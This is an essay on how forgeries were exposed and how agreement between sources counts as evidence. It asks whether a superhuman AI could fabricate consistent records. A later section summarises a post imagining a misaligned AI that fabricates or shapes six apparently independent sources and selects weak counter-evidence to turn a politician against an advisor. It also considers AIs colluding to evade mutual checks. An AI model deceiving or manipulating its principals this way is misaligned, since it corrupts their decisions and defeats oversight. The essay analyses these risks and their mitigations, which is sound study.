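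Hofmann's best-known forgery was the Salamander Letter, supposedly written in 1830 by Martin Harris, an early Mormon. In it a white salamander, rather than an angel, guards the golden plates from which Joseph Smith said he had translated the Book of Mormon. The FBI's laboratory found nothing wrong with the letter. Kenneth Rendell, the dealer who had compared the capitals in the Hitler Diaries, examined it in 1984 and again in early 1986, shortly before Hofmann's arrest, and could not find the normal signs of forgery either time. The Los Angeles Times' *Letter Bought by Mormon Church Ruled a Forgery* reports that by the second examination he could see those signs plainly in the other papers that prosecutors showed him.

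The letter did well partly because examiners compared it with a sample of Harris's handwriting from the church archives that Hofmann himself had traded to the church years before. Hofmann seems to have planted the sample on purpose, whereas Kujau's forgeries ended up among the comparison samples for the diaries through carelessness.

Hofmann's downfall began with debt. According to Jones's *The White Salamander Murders*, he had promised buyers the McLellin Collection, a large set of early Mormon papers that he did not have and could not forge in time. The church had helped him get a $185,000 bank loan to buy it. According to Plummer's *The Forgery Murders* (1995), he was also spending the money he expected from the Oath, and he began writing bad cheques. On 15 October 1985 his bombs killed Steven Christensen, who had bought the Salamander Letter and was pressing him for the collection, and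 Kathleen Sheets, the wife of Christensen's former business partner. The next day a third bomb went off in Hofmann's car and injured him.

Hofmann told the police that a package had fallen to the floor of the car as he opened the door, but the bomb squad could tell from the wreck that the bomb had exploded on the front seat while he was inside. Detectives then searched his house and found an envelope with the name "Mike Hansen" on it. After going through tens of thousands of paper receipts by hand, they found that a Mike Hansen had bought mercury switches like those in the bombs. In the basement, they also found a photographic negative for the printing plate of a second copy of the Oath.

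The forensic discovery came later. George Throckmorton, a document examiner for the state of Utah, had been amused to read that experts had "proven" the Salamander Letter genuine, because he knew they had tested only whether its paper and ink were the right kind. He persuaded the prosecutors to let him examine Hofmann's documents, and brought in William Flynn, an examiner from Arizona. Under the microscope, Throckmorton noticed that the ink on one of them had cracked in a pattern like alligator skin.

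Throckmorton asked Flynn to hand him papers without telling him whether they had come from Hofmann. He got the first two right and the next two wrong, and gave up on the idea. Then the archive's director looked up who had supplied the papers in the "non-Hofmann" pile, and several had come from Hofmann. Once they had corrected the piles, Throckmorton was right every time.

The two men made their own forgeries until they could reproduce the cracks. The ink had cracked because the treatment that made it look old reacted with an ingredient Hofmann included to match 19th-century ink, so a less faithful imitation would not have cracked. The men then examined more than 600 documents and, by Plummer's count, found proof of forgery in more than 100 of Hofmann's.

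Anyone with a microscope could have seen these cracks all along. But a crack in one old letter could have come from the way it was stored. The cracks became evidence only when examiners sorted many letters by who had supplied them, which they had no reason to do while Hofmann was a respected dealer. Even an outright contradiction had not exposed him. *The Truth Is the Most Important Thing*, an essay on Hofmann's motives, describes a land deed dated 1822 and signed by Solomon Spaulding, who had died in 1816. The book dealer Steve Barnett noticed the date but still bought the deed, at a much lower price, for the other signature on it.

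The Hofmann case is mixed evidence that inconsistencies expose forgeries. His documents contained inconsistencies, but people didn't look for them until two murders gave them reason to. A forger with the same skill and no debts might have gone undetected for much longer.

### What is a passed test worth?

Throckmorton's view of the Salamander Letter is standard among people who test materials. *The contribution of material analysis to the identification of forged writing materials*, which deals with fragments offered as Dead Sea Scrolls, states that even after every appropriate test, an analyst can say only that nothing contradicts the assumption that the object is genuine. A recent forger could have used old paper, old ink recipes and the right minerals.

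The asymmetry follows from how evidence changes the odds:

odds of genuine after a pass = odds before × P(pass if genuine) / P(pass if forged)

Suppose that 98 per cent of genuine documents and 10 per cent of crude forgeries pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by almost ten. If forgers improve until 90 per cent of their forgeries pass, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.09, so it is very weak evidence that a document is genuine. A failure is still useful evidence. It multiplies the odds of forgery by five, because 10 per cent of forgeries fail and only 2 per cent of genuine documents do.

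I think this means that the more capable a superhuman fabricator is, the less anyone should be reassured when its evidence passes expert tests.

Museums and archives also can't test objects as thoroughly as a crime laboratory can. Forensic scientists usually cut out samples and compare them with reference materials. Curators often insist on methods that leave the object unharmed, and historical materials vary a lot and good reference samples are scarce. Rejecting everything that looks doubtful isn't safe either. Hoving liked to quote the art historian Max Friedländer's remark that calling a genuine piece false is as bad a mistake as collecting a fake.

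### One digit in a Lincoln pardon

One of the papers Throckmorton and Flynn examined was an old promissory note. The ink on the front was smooth, but the ink of Joseph Smith's signature on the back had cracked. Hofmann had taken a real note of modest value and forged only the signature.

An even smaller change, to a single digit, altered the date of a pardon in the US National Archives. Abraham Lincoln pardoned Patrick Murphy, a Union soldier convicted of desertion, on 14 April 1864. In 1998 Thomas Lowry, a Lincoln researcher, won national attention for reporting that the pardon was dated 14 April 1865, the day John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln. That date would have made it perhaps Lincoln's last official act, and the Archives displayed it in the same hall as the Declaration of Independence. The National Archives (2011) announced that Lowry had confessed in January 2011 to taking a pen into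 the research room and changing the 4 to a 5. Barakat reported in *Virginia Historian Thomas P. Lowry Denies Tampering with Abraham Lincoln Pardon* that he later denied it.

The alteration went undetected for more than a decade because almost everything about the pardon was genuine. Lincoln had written it, on paper of the right age, about a real soldier with a real court martial. Its provenance was excellent, since the government had kept it. The pardon would have passed nearly all the tests that exposed the Hitler Diaries. If each invented detail carries a 2 per cent risk of a detectable mistake, a forger who invents a document with a hundred such details has about a 13 per cent chance of making no detectable mistakes, while someone who changes one detail in a real document has a 98 per cent chance.

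The "5" in the pardon's date exposed the forgery. Trevor Plante, an archivist, thought it was darker than the rest of the date and seemed to have another number underneath. Any photograph or transcription made before 1998 would also have shown the original year, and Lowry could not have altered copies he did not know about.

This method requires a genuine document that is already very close to the lie. Lowry was lucky to have one with the right day and month. Changing a digit could not have produced the Hitler Diaries. But many consequential facts are as small as a date, a dose or an account number, and a fabricator with access to the original record can change one and leave everything around it true.

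### Piltdown Man and the Vinland Map

In December 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor and amateur fossil hunter, and Arthur Smith Woodward of the British Museum announced that they had found an ancestor of modern humans in a gravel pit at Piltdown in Sussex. It had a human-like skull and an ape-like jaw. Doubters suggested that the skull and jaw came from different animals, but Dawson's report of a second find in 1915 convinced some of them. Piltdown Man stayed in the scientific record for about forty years.

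In 1949, Kenneth Oakley ran the first chemical test that could have exposed the Piltdown forgery. Buried bone slowly takes up fluorine from groundwater, so bones that have lain together should contain similar amounts. Oakley found that the remains were much younger than people had thought. But the method was too imprecise on tiny samples to show a difference between the jaw and the skull, so to people who assumed both were real fossils, the results seemed to support the view that they belonged together.

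Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark (1953) exposed the Piltdown forgery that November in *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem*. Joseph Weiner had proposed that the jaw was a doctored modern ape's jaw, and he showed that a filed and stained chimpanzee tooth looked remarkably like the Piltdown teeth. The deciding measurement was nitrogen, which bone loses as its protein decays. Fresh bone contained 4.1 per cent and the Piltdown jaw 3.9 per cent, but the skull averaged only 1.4 per cent. If a gelatine preservative had added nitrogen to the jaw, the porous skull should have absorbed more of it than the dense teeth, but the teeth contained far more nitrogen. An improved fluorine test also indicated that the jaw was more recent than the skull, with about 0.1 per cent fluorine in the skull and less than 0.03 per cent in the jaw.

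Scientists in 1912 could have found signs of forgery in the Piltdown remains, since a microscope would have shown flat, sharp-edged surfaces and fine scratches on the teeth. Hazell (1959), in *The Elimination of Piltdown Man*, recalls that a dental surgeon named Lyne pointed out that the canine tooth had the heavy wear of an old animal but the open root of a young one. An eminent dental anatomist scornfully dismissed him, and other experts followed. The museum also made detection harder by locking away the originals and giving most researchers plaster casts, which couldn't be used to measure the nitrogen in the jaw.

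But the later tests set the forger a harder problem. To pass the nitrogen test, he would have needed an ape's jaw that had been buried about as long as the skull, and such jaws are very hard to find. De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues reported in *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created 'Piltdown man'* (2016) that DNA from the canine found at the first site matched DNA from a molar found at the second. They concluded that both teeth probably came from one orang-utan, which points to Dawson as the culprit because he was the link between the sites.

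The Vinland Map shows part of North America and supposedly dates from the 1440s, which would mean that Europeans had mapped Norse discoveries there before Columbus sailed. The British Museum rejected it in 1957 as a suspected forgery. Yale published it in 1965, after the donor's demand for secrecy had limited the authentication to three scholars, and historians objected within a year. The map shows Greenland as an island with a remarkably accurate coast, although probably nobody in the 1440s had sailed around it. Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map* also lists 17th-century Latin and phrases drawn from 19th-century scholarship.

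In 1973 an analysis that Yale paid for found anatase in the Vinland Map's ink. Ink makers did not use this titanium compound until the 1920s, according to Michigan Public (2021). But the analysts had tested only a few microscopic spots, and defenders argued that the samples were too small or contaminated, as Smithsonian magazine's *Viking Map of North America Identified as 20th-Century Forgery* recounts. Scientific American's *New Findings Fan Debate over Origin of Vinland Map* reports that one team dated the parchment to 1434 while another found that the ink was modern. Both could be right, since a forger can draw on old parchment.

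In September 2021, Yale announced the result of scanning the entire Vinland Map with X-rays, which make each element give off characteristic radiation. The scan found modern titanium wherever there was ink. Raymond Clemens, the curator, said this was the same compound found in 1973. The new scan ruled out the argument that testing another part of the map would have given a different result.

### Would an AI's forgeries date?

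Anthony Grafton, a historian at Princeton, argued in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that forgers pushed critics to invent better methods, then learned those methods and forged better. One of his examples is Annius of Viterbo, an Italian friar who in 1498 published forged ancient histories along with rules for deciding which historians to trust. The rules favoured his own forgeries. Another example is the scholar Isaac Casaubon, who showed in 1614 that writings ascribed to the ancient Egyptian sage Hermes Trismegistus used Greek words and ideas from long after his supposed lifetime.

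Hofmann fits this pattern closely. He read about famous forgeries and asked experts how they detected fakes. Flynn could not explain the cracked ink until he found the missing ingredient in a book that detectives had seized from Hofmann's house.

I think the forger's half of Grafton's argument is stronger when the forger is an AI, because an AI could learn from every published exposure at once, while Hofmann had to learn gradually from books and conversations. The critic's half is less certain. Critics learn mainly from the forgeries they catch, so if the best ones go undetected, critics stop learning while the forger continues. But Flynn and Throckmorton learned a lot by making forgeries themselves, and critics with comparable AI systems could do the same on a huge scale. Whether the two sides keep pace with each other may depend mostly on which has the better systems.

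Friedländer was optimistic for a different reason. He thought forgeries had to be sold soon after they were made, because a forger and his first customers share their period's view of the old master, so the customers notice nothing odd. A generation later, people see differently and start to notice the traits of the forger's own period.

Piltdown Man is a good example, if one stretches "taste" to include scientific theory. In 1912, anthropologists expected an early human to have a large brain and an ape's jaw. The fossils found later elsewhere had the reverse combination, and Piltdown became, in Hazell's words, "the odd man out". The Vinland Map would have suited the American enthusiasm for Vikings in the early 20th century. The Salamander Letter appealed to historians already interested in Joseph Smith and folk magic. However, these are only the forgeries we know about, and Friedländer could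 not have counted any that never came to look dated.

An AI might avoid leaving traces of its own period's style. It could study how each generation has imagined the past, then find and remove the habits of its own, so this seems to me like a mistake that enough skill could prevent. Future discoveries would be harder to account for. An AI that had read everything in print in 1912 might have given Piltdown Man better teeth and a more convincing stain, but it would still have had to guess what quarrymen in South Africa would dig up in 1924.

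## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence if a single cause could have made both wrong. A buyer who distrusts laboratory tests can look for a second record that confirms the first. A matching bill of sale, for example, makes a letter seem more trustworthy, since a forger would have had to fake both. But Kujau's forgeries passed partly because examiners compared them with other Kujau forgeries.

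### Five reports of one event

A report changes the odds in the same way as a passed laboratory test. Statisticians call the number that multiplies the earlier odds the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(report if the event happened) / P(report if it did not)

Suppose a harbour clerk has a 0.8 probability of reporting that a certain ship sailed last night if it did, and a 0.2 probability of reporting this if it stayed in port. The report is four times as likely if the ship sailed, so odds of 1 to 100 that it sailed become 4 to 100 after the report.

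Now suppose that five sources, each as good as the clerk, all report that the ship sailed. *Independent sources* are sources whose errors have no common cause, so that one being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. If the five are independent, their ratios multiply:

(0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024

Odds of 1 to 100 become about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 per cent.

Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that one party controls all five sources and has them all give the same answer. To be generous, assume that this party is as truthful as a single clerk. The five can then agree either because they are independent and happen to match, or because the party told them what to report:

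P(all five report it if the ship sailed) = 0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2949 + 0.0800 = 0.3749

P(all five report it if it did not) = 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0003 + 0.0200 = 0.0203

likelihood ratio = 0.3749 / 0.0203 ≈ 18

The same odds of 1 to 100 now rise only to 18 to 100, or about 16 per cent. The rise is smaller because of the second line. Five independent sources would almost never make the same mistake, so nearly all the false agreement comes from the small chance of control.

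A fabricator would probably be less truthful than the clerk. If the party has all five report that the ship sailed, whether or not it did, the last terms become 0.1 × 1 in both lines and the ratio falls to 3.9. Five matching reports are then slightly weaker evidence than one report from a clerk nobody controls.

| Chance that one party controls all five | Factor if the party is as truthful as one source | Factor if the party always reports the event |
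|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.1% | 631 | 249 |
| 1% | 143 | 32 |
| 10% | 18 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 |

Adding more sources does not solve the problem. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the more truthful party controls the sources, agreement among four gives a factor of 21, among five 18, and among twenty only 4.5. Twenty honest sources that each miss a fifth of real events would all report a real sailing only about once in ninety times, so perfect agreement among that many begins to suggest that one party controls them all.

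More accurate sources strengthen the evidence, but only to a limit. If the controlling party always reports the event, the probability of agreement is at most 1 when the event happened and at least 0.1 when it did not. The factor therefore stays below 10, no matter how many sources there are or how accurate they would be without that control.

The 10 per cent is the hard number to estimate. A source's past errors give some idea of its accuracy, but a party that secretly controls five sources has a strong reason to make them look separate.

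### What philosophers have proved about agreement

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make even an improbable story very probable. A false witness has so many stories to choose from that several choosing the same one would be like repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the passage.

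Lewis's marbles explain why people find agreement on details so convincing. Five witnesses who independently made up a ship's cargo would be unlikely to all say 412 crates of lemons. Precise agreement therefore makes independent error unlikely, but one author could still be behind all five accounts, as with the forged train ticket and hotel bill. Lewis recognized this, remarking that if agreement counted without independence, "unreliable reporters would be working in the interest of truth" whenever they met to make their stories match. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, quotes the remark and adds that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it.

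Witnesses can fail to be independent without conspiring. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but their fit would be weak evidence if the three sources had conferred, and equally weak if all three had seen only the jacket and two had guessed the rest from it.

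Bovens and Hartmann also give a general formula for *n* independent, equally reliable sources that each report one claim:

P(all claims true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the claims are false, and *x* is the chance that a source reports a false claim divided by the chance that it reports a true one. In the harbour example, all five sources make the same claim, so either none of the claims is false or all five are, and only a₀ and a₅ remain. Since *x* is 0.2 / 0.8, *x*⁵ is 1/1,024, the same factor as before. If the sources are no better than coin flips, *x* is 1, the denominator is 1, and the reports change nothing.

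That last case settled a dispute over whether agreement between independent witnesses could justify belief even if no single witness had any credibility. Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, had argued in 1985 that it could. Olsson proved that it can't, given the usual definition of independence. Agreement can only amplify credibility that the witnesses already have. If a thousand witnesses each answered by flipping a coin, their answers would contain no information about the ship, even if they all agreed.

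Olsson's book *Against Coherence* (2005) went further. It showed that no score for how well a set of claims hangs together can ensure that a higher score means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and somewhat reliable. Many philosophers had hoped to find one that could. Bovens and Hartmann had published a similar result in 2003. They found pairs of three-claim stories in which the more probable story depends on how reliable the sources are, so no fixed ranking can be right at every level of reliability.

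These proofs rest on assumptions that some philosophers reject. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, objects that the scores depend only on what the reports say. Five different witnesses telling the same unlikely story are impressive evidence, while one witness repeating it five times adds no support, even though the content is the same. Huemer also points out that reports that are worthless on their own could support a story together if they were more likely to match when it was true than when it was false. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, tests the results against a model based on how well claims explain one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, simulations indicate that for most proposed scores, the more coherent story is usually more probable.

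None of these replies helps much against a fabricator who controls the sources. Huemer's exception requires false reports to match less often than true ones, and such a fabricator can make them match every time. His complaint about the repeated story is more useful here, because it shifts attention from how well the reports fit together to how many parties are behind them.

### Records that one person planted

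John Drewe, a British con man, found a way to make buyers miscount their independent sources. In 1986 he answered an advertisement that the painter John Myatt had placed in the magazine *Private Eye*, offering "genuine fakes" for £150, according to The Art Newspaper. Drewe went on to commission more than 200 paintings in the style of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson, according to the V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact*.

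Myatt's paintings were not very good, and *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) says that he used ordinary household paint. Houghton, who ran the library and archive at the Tate, the London museum that Drewe deceived, thinks the paperwork persuaded people to look no further. Drewe forged letters and bills of sale. He also replaced exhibition catalogues in the Tate's library and the National Art Library with versions that included Myatt's fakes, and a photograph of a fake Giacometti turned up in a bound album from a 1950s gallery. One Nicholson expert doubted a picture, but when he saw the papers he decided he must be mistaken.

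A careful buyer could have checked the painting against its bill of sale and then found it in a catalogue at a library, but Drewe had made or commissioned all three. The sources looked independent, especially the library, which had nothing to gain from the sale. Libraries watch for theft, but few had considered that someone might add items to their collections. Drewe had also given the Tate's archive £20,000 towards cataloguing. Houghton suspects he wanted to gain special status and get useful collections opened sooner.

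Drewe's incomplete control helped to expose him. Dealers who had received copies of sale documents asked the Tate's archivist to confirm that the originals were in her collection. She could not find them. At first she suspected misfiling or theft, and later that the originals had never existed. Meanwhile, the Giacometti Foundation had noticed a surge of doubtful works with doubtful papers. But for some time no one acted on the archivist's reports, because nothing concrete tied Drewe to the forgeries. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 1999. That October, The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) reported that nearly 200 of the paintings might still be on the market and that the newspaper had tracked down 40.

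A few years later, forged papers were found in Britain's National Archives at Kew. They seemed to show that Churchill's government had ordered the murder of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and held secret peace talks with the Nazis. The archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* counts 29 forgeries, all cited in three books by the historian Martin Allen published between 2000 and 2005.

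A historian had written to the archive with doubts in October 2004, but a limited examination was inconclusive. In June 2005 the journalist Ben Fenton looked at the papers himself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Rewriting History in Great Britain* lists what he noticed, including pencil lines under some signatures and wrong diplomatic titles. His newspaper paid for tests on five documents, and all five were forgeries. In one of the 29, Victor Mallet called himself "His Majesty's Ambassador in Sweden" in October 1943, when his rank was lower. Kujau made much the same mistake with Gürtner's title, and a better-informed forger would have avoided it.

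A pattern across the documents was more telling. History News Network's *Martin Allen*, an extract from Fenton's later account, reports that the 29 papers came from 12 files and purported to be by various officials, but were all typed on just four typewriters. An archive expert also observed that the papers' contents had little or no connection to the files that held them. One forger or a small group had probably produced what looked like separate officials confirming one another. The archive later judged six of the papers to be forgeries without laboratory tests, because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries.

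Allen denies making or planting the papers, and his lawyer says he believed they were genuine. Prosecutors said they had enough evidence to charge him but that a trial was not in the public interest, citing his ill health. No court has therefore tested the case against him, and nobody has established who the forger was.

### Networks of controlled agents

Drewe could only guess what his buyers would believe, but during the Second World War British intelligence could often find out what the Germans would believe. According to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*, the Security Service (MI5) turned 120 German agents into double agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee coordinated the false information these agents sent to Germany so that their stories would not contradict one another. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, later wrote that Britain "actively ran and controlled"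 German espionage in the country.

Masterman considered Juan Pujol García, a Catalan businessman code-named GARBO, the best of the agents. Pujol and his MI5 case officer convinced the Germans that he had 28 sub-agents, some as far away as Ceylon. None of them existed, so a German officer who checked one sub-agent's report against another's was comparing two reports from the same source.

GARBO helped persuade the Germans that the main Allied landing in June 1944 would come near Calais, and that Normandy was a diversion. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that Germany had halted or never sent some of the divisions it had meant to move to Normandy. The Germans awarded GARBO the Iron Cross.

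Unlike most fabricators, the British could check whether their target believed them. Early in the war, radio contacts between another double agent, SNOW, and his German controllers revealed the frequencies and message headings that German intelligence used. As HistoryNet recounts, codebreakers could then pick out other German intelligence traffic across Europe. Norman Holmes Pearson, who had worked in American counter-espionage, explains in a foreword to Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) that intercepted messages let the British judge how the enemy received each deception. They could then drop stories the Germans doubted and build on those they believed.

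They also sent a good deal of true information, which officers called "chicken feed", to build up an agent's credibility for the moment when a lie would matter. An agent's accurate reports came from occasions when his controllers wanted him to be right, so even a long record of them is little evidence that he is right on the one occasion when they want him to be wrong. The record therefore doesn't justify giving that report the high likelihood ratio it seems to deserve.

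The CIA was later deceived as the Germans had been. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, told the agency that almost all the Cubans it had recruited as spies were working for Havana, some of them for many years. Comparing two recruits' reports would not have exposed the deception if Cuban intelligence had prepared both. The CIA learned the extent of the deception from Aspillaga, whom Havana no longer controlled.

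Suspecting that sources are under common control can also do harm. The Soviet Union had five excellent spies in Britain, the Cambridge Five. One of them, Anthony Blunt, worked inside MI5 and supplied so much that Moscow began to think it too good to be true. In 1943, Andrew writes, Soviet intelligence concluded that all five were part of a British double-cross, and it did not accept that their reports were genuine until a few months before D-Day. In the harbour example, too, perfect agreement ought to raise suspicion. If the ship was equally likely to have sailed or stayed, five matching reports raise the chance of common control from 10 to about 25 per cent, which still leaves a chance of about 75 per cent that the sources are honest. Moscow had reason to suspect its spies, but it dismissed years of good intelligence because it treated that suspicion as a finding.

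### Would AI add independent sources or merge them?

*The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an online essay, argues that AI will make lasting deception harder. People and organisations leave data in phones, doorbell cameras and many other places, and AI makes it easy to compare all of it. A fabrication would have to match the data from every sensor for as long as anyone kept it. In the essay's words, "the space of plausible falsehoods shrinks" as independent constraints multiply.

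The harbour example supports this as long as some of the sensors are outside the fabricator's control. Suppose the ship stayed in port and the fabricator wants people to think it sailed. Each sensor the fabricator doesn't control has an 80 per cent chance of conflicting with the lie. The lie then has a 20 per cent chance of passing without a conflict if there is one such sensor, less than 1 per cent if there are three, and about 0.03 per cent if there are five.

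Agreement between sensors is stronger evidence when they have separate owners, even if every sensor can be corrupted. Suppose each of the five sources independently has a 10 per cent chance of having a dishonest owner who always reports that the ship sailed. Each source then reports a sailing with probability 0.82 if the ship sailed and 0.28 if it didn't, so five matching reports multiply the odds that it sailed by (0.82 / 0.28)⁵, or about 215. When a single party had a 10 per cent chance of controlling all five, the factor was 3.9. Each source is equally likely to be corrupt in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the corruption is shared.

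The essay concedes this, calling decentralised control its more critical assumption and saying that if one party monopolised enough of the sensing and analysis, fabrication "may persist almost indefinitely". A large number of sensors can easily give a false impression that control is decentralised. If fifty households on a street each own a doorbell camera but one company stores all the footage, anyone who can alter that company's records can alter all fifty recordings at once.

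A second post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes how shared control might look to a busy politician. The politician's AI warns that a long-serving advisor is secretly disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed that the advisor is hardly ever in the office, a think-tank report finds that his advice has been consistently bad, and angry emails from constituents demand action on the issue he said to ignore. By the time the politician decides, six other sources have confirmed the warning. The same AI wrote or shaped most of this evidence, and all six sources trace back to it in some way.

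If the politician treated these as six independent sources, each as good as the harbour clerk, they would multiply the odds of disloyalty by 4⁶, or 4,096. But the right factor is 1 if the AI would have arranged all six whether or not the advisor was loyal. The AI has also given excellent advice for months, so the politician would naturally trust it, much as the Germans trusted GARBO because of his accurate reports.

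The chief of staff is the weak point in this story because he can walk down the corridor and talk to the advisor, and so can the politician. That conversation could expose even an AI that controlled every document in the building. According to the post, people won't often have it, because the AI makes many surprising claims that turn out to be true, nothing marks this one as different, and officials who stop to check everything will fall behind rivals who don't. That seems plausible for routine decisions, but less so for dismissing a trusted colleague.

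The post's other argument is harder to answer. The AI also chooses what the politician sees, and when asked for evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest. This can mislead without any forgery. Suppose that 25 honest, independent sensors watch the harbour and that the ship stayed in port. On average, five of them will wrongly report that it sailed. An AI trying to convince people that the ship sailed has a 58 per cent chance of finding at least five such reports, and it can pass on five and leave out the rest. If the ship did sail, the AI will almost certainly find five. The five reports therefore multiply the odds that it sailed by only 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7, whereas they would multiply them by 1,024 if they came from the only five sensors in the harbour. With 50 sensors to choose from, the chance of finding five false reports rises to 98 per cent, and the factor falls to barely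 above 1.

So more sensors can make it easier for an AI to deceive by selecting reports, even while they make outright fabrication harder. The essay on surveillance similarly predicts that deceivers will rely less on false information and more on controlling attention. But someone who saw all 25 reports would not be fooled. Five reports for the sailing and twenty against it multiply its odds by 4⁵ / 4²⁰, or about one billionth. Independent sensors protect a decision-maker who can see, or at least count, the reports that the AI left out.

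The post on persuasion proposes giving AIs with conflicting goals the chance to expose one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government. It argues that neither measure would probably be enough, since AIs with different goals might still collude, and a rival AI might not be in a position to notice the lie. Such measures still seem worth trying. If a controlling party always reports the event, cutting the chance of common control from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the value of five matching reports from 3.9 to 32. Adding more sources of the same quality while the chance stays at 10 per cent could never raise that value above about 5.

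## Does more intelligence make a false account easier to keep consistent?

A party that controls five sources can easily have them all report that a ship sailed. A detailed account is harder to keep consistent, because its dates, places and names also have to fit together. Greater intelligence helps a lot in avoiding contradictions within such an account, but much less in avoiding contradictions with records that others made.

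### Inventing the records or inventing the event

One way to build a false account is to write the records one at a time and repair each clash as it turns up. The number of pairs that could clash grows roughly with the square of the number of records:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Ten records form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair independently has a 1 per cent chance of clashing, ten records will contain no clash about 64 per cent of the time, but a hundred will contain about fifty clashes on average. Changing one of the hundred to match a second can also make it clash with any of the other 98. Some contradictions appear only when three or more records are compared. If one email puts lunch before the phone call, another puts the phone call before the site visit, and a third puts the site visit before lunch, any two are compatible but the three can't all be true.

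The other way to keep false records consistent is to imagine one complete event and work out what each record would contain if it had happened. True records agree because one event caused them all, and this method imitates that. If the imagined meeting ended at 4.10, the forger works out the times in both the minutes and the taxi receipt from that, without having to compare the two. For a hundred records, the forger does this a hundred times instead of comparing 4,950 pairs.

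A false account still fails wherever the fabricator has left the event incomplete. If he never decided who chaired a meeting, two records may name different people. A human liar can remember only so many invented details, so sooner or later he improvises. An AI could settle far more details in advance and look them up later. The next section covers how reliably current systems do this.

### An average that cannot exist

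Research fraud provides a small example of the difference. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe a simple check on published averages. They illustrate it with a spoof study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The spoof gives the average rating as 5.19. But 28 whole numbers add up to a whole number, and no whole number divided by 28 rounds to 5.19:

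145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur. Someone who makes up an average therefore has roughly a 72 per cent chance of picking an impossible one. The test gets weaker as the sample grows, and it can detect nothing in averages reported to two decimal places once the sample reaches 100.

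GRIM catches a fabricator who writes down an average without inventing the answers behind it. Someone who invented 28 answers and calculated their average correctly would always pass.

Checking for impossible averages also catches honest mistakes, which seem to be common. Brown and Heathers found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. Researchers supplied data or details for nine papers, and all nine contained reporting errors. Most of the causes were mundane. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, and another had excluded several participants from the analysis but not from the reported head count.

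A second published number can help distinguish invention from a typing error. Papers that compare two groups often report a *t* statistic, which measures the difference between their averages relative to the spread of the answers. If a researcher mistypes an average, it will not match the *t* that the software calculated from the real answers. In the spoof, both groups have impossible averages, yet the reported *t* of 3.56 is exactly what a calculator gives for them. Brown and Heathers say such an exact match may be a sign that someone entered made-up averages into an online calculator. This fabricator did calculate one number from others, but he started from the averages instead of the answers.

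### A meeting that never took place

Suppose a company that makes train brakes wants a regulator to believe that its six-member safety committee met on Thursday 14 March and approved a new design. The committee never met. The company fakes an attendance sheet, minutes, an email circulating the minutes and a member's expense claim for a taxi. If it bases all four on the same imagined meeting, they will agree on the time, the room and who was there. But they must also fit genuine records that other people hold.

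| The company writes | Somebody else holds | The two clash if |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance sheet naming the chief engineer | Airline's passenger list | The chief engineer was on a flight that afternoon |
| Minutes placing the meeting in Room 4 | Landlord's repair log | Electricians had closed Room 4 |
| Minutes discussing a test report | Laboratory's dispatch record | The laboratory did not send the report until 15 March |
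| Email sending the minutes round | A member's mailbox with an outside provider | No such email arrived |
| Taxi expense claim | Taxi firm's trip data | No car made the trip |

The difficulty now is keeping the invented account consistent with the true records. Deriving all the false records from one imagined event removes none of these five possible clashes, but it makes them easier to fix if the company finds them early, because it can move the imagined meeting to Room 6 and derive the false records again. Once the regulator has the minutes, the company can no longer change the room from Room 4.

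In research on lying, *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag) distinguishes four kinds of consistency: within a statement, between one person's statements, between the statements of people in a group, and between a statement and the evidence. Liars can rehearse for the first three, and are often about as consistent as truth-tellers on them. But liars who don't know what evidence the police hold are more likely than truth-tellers to contradict it.

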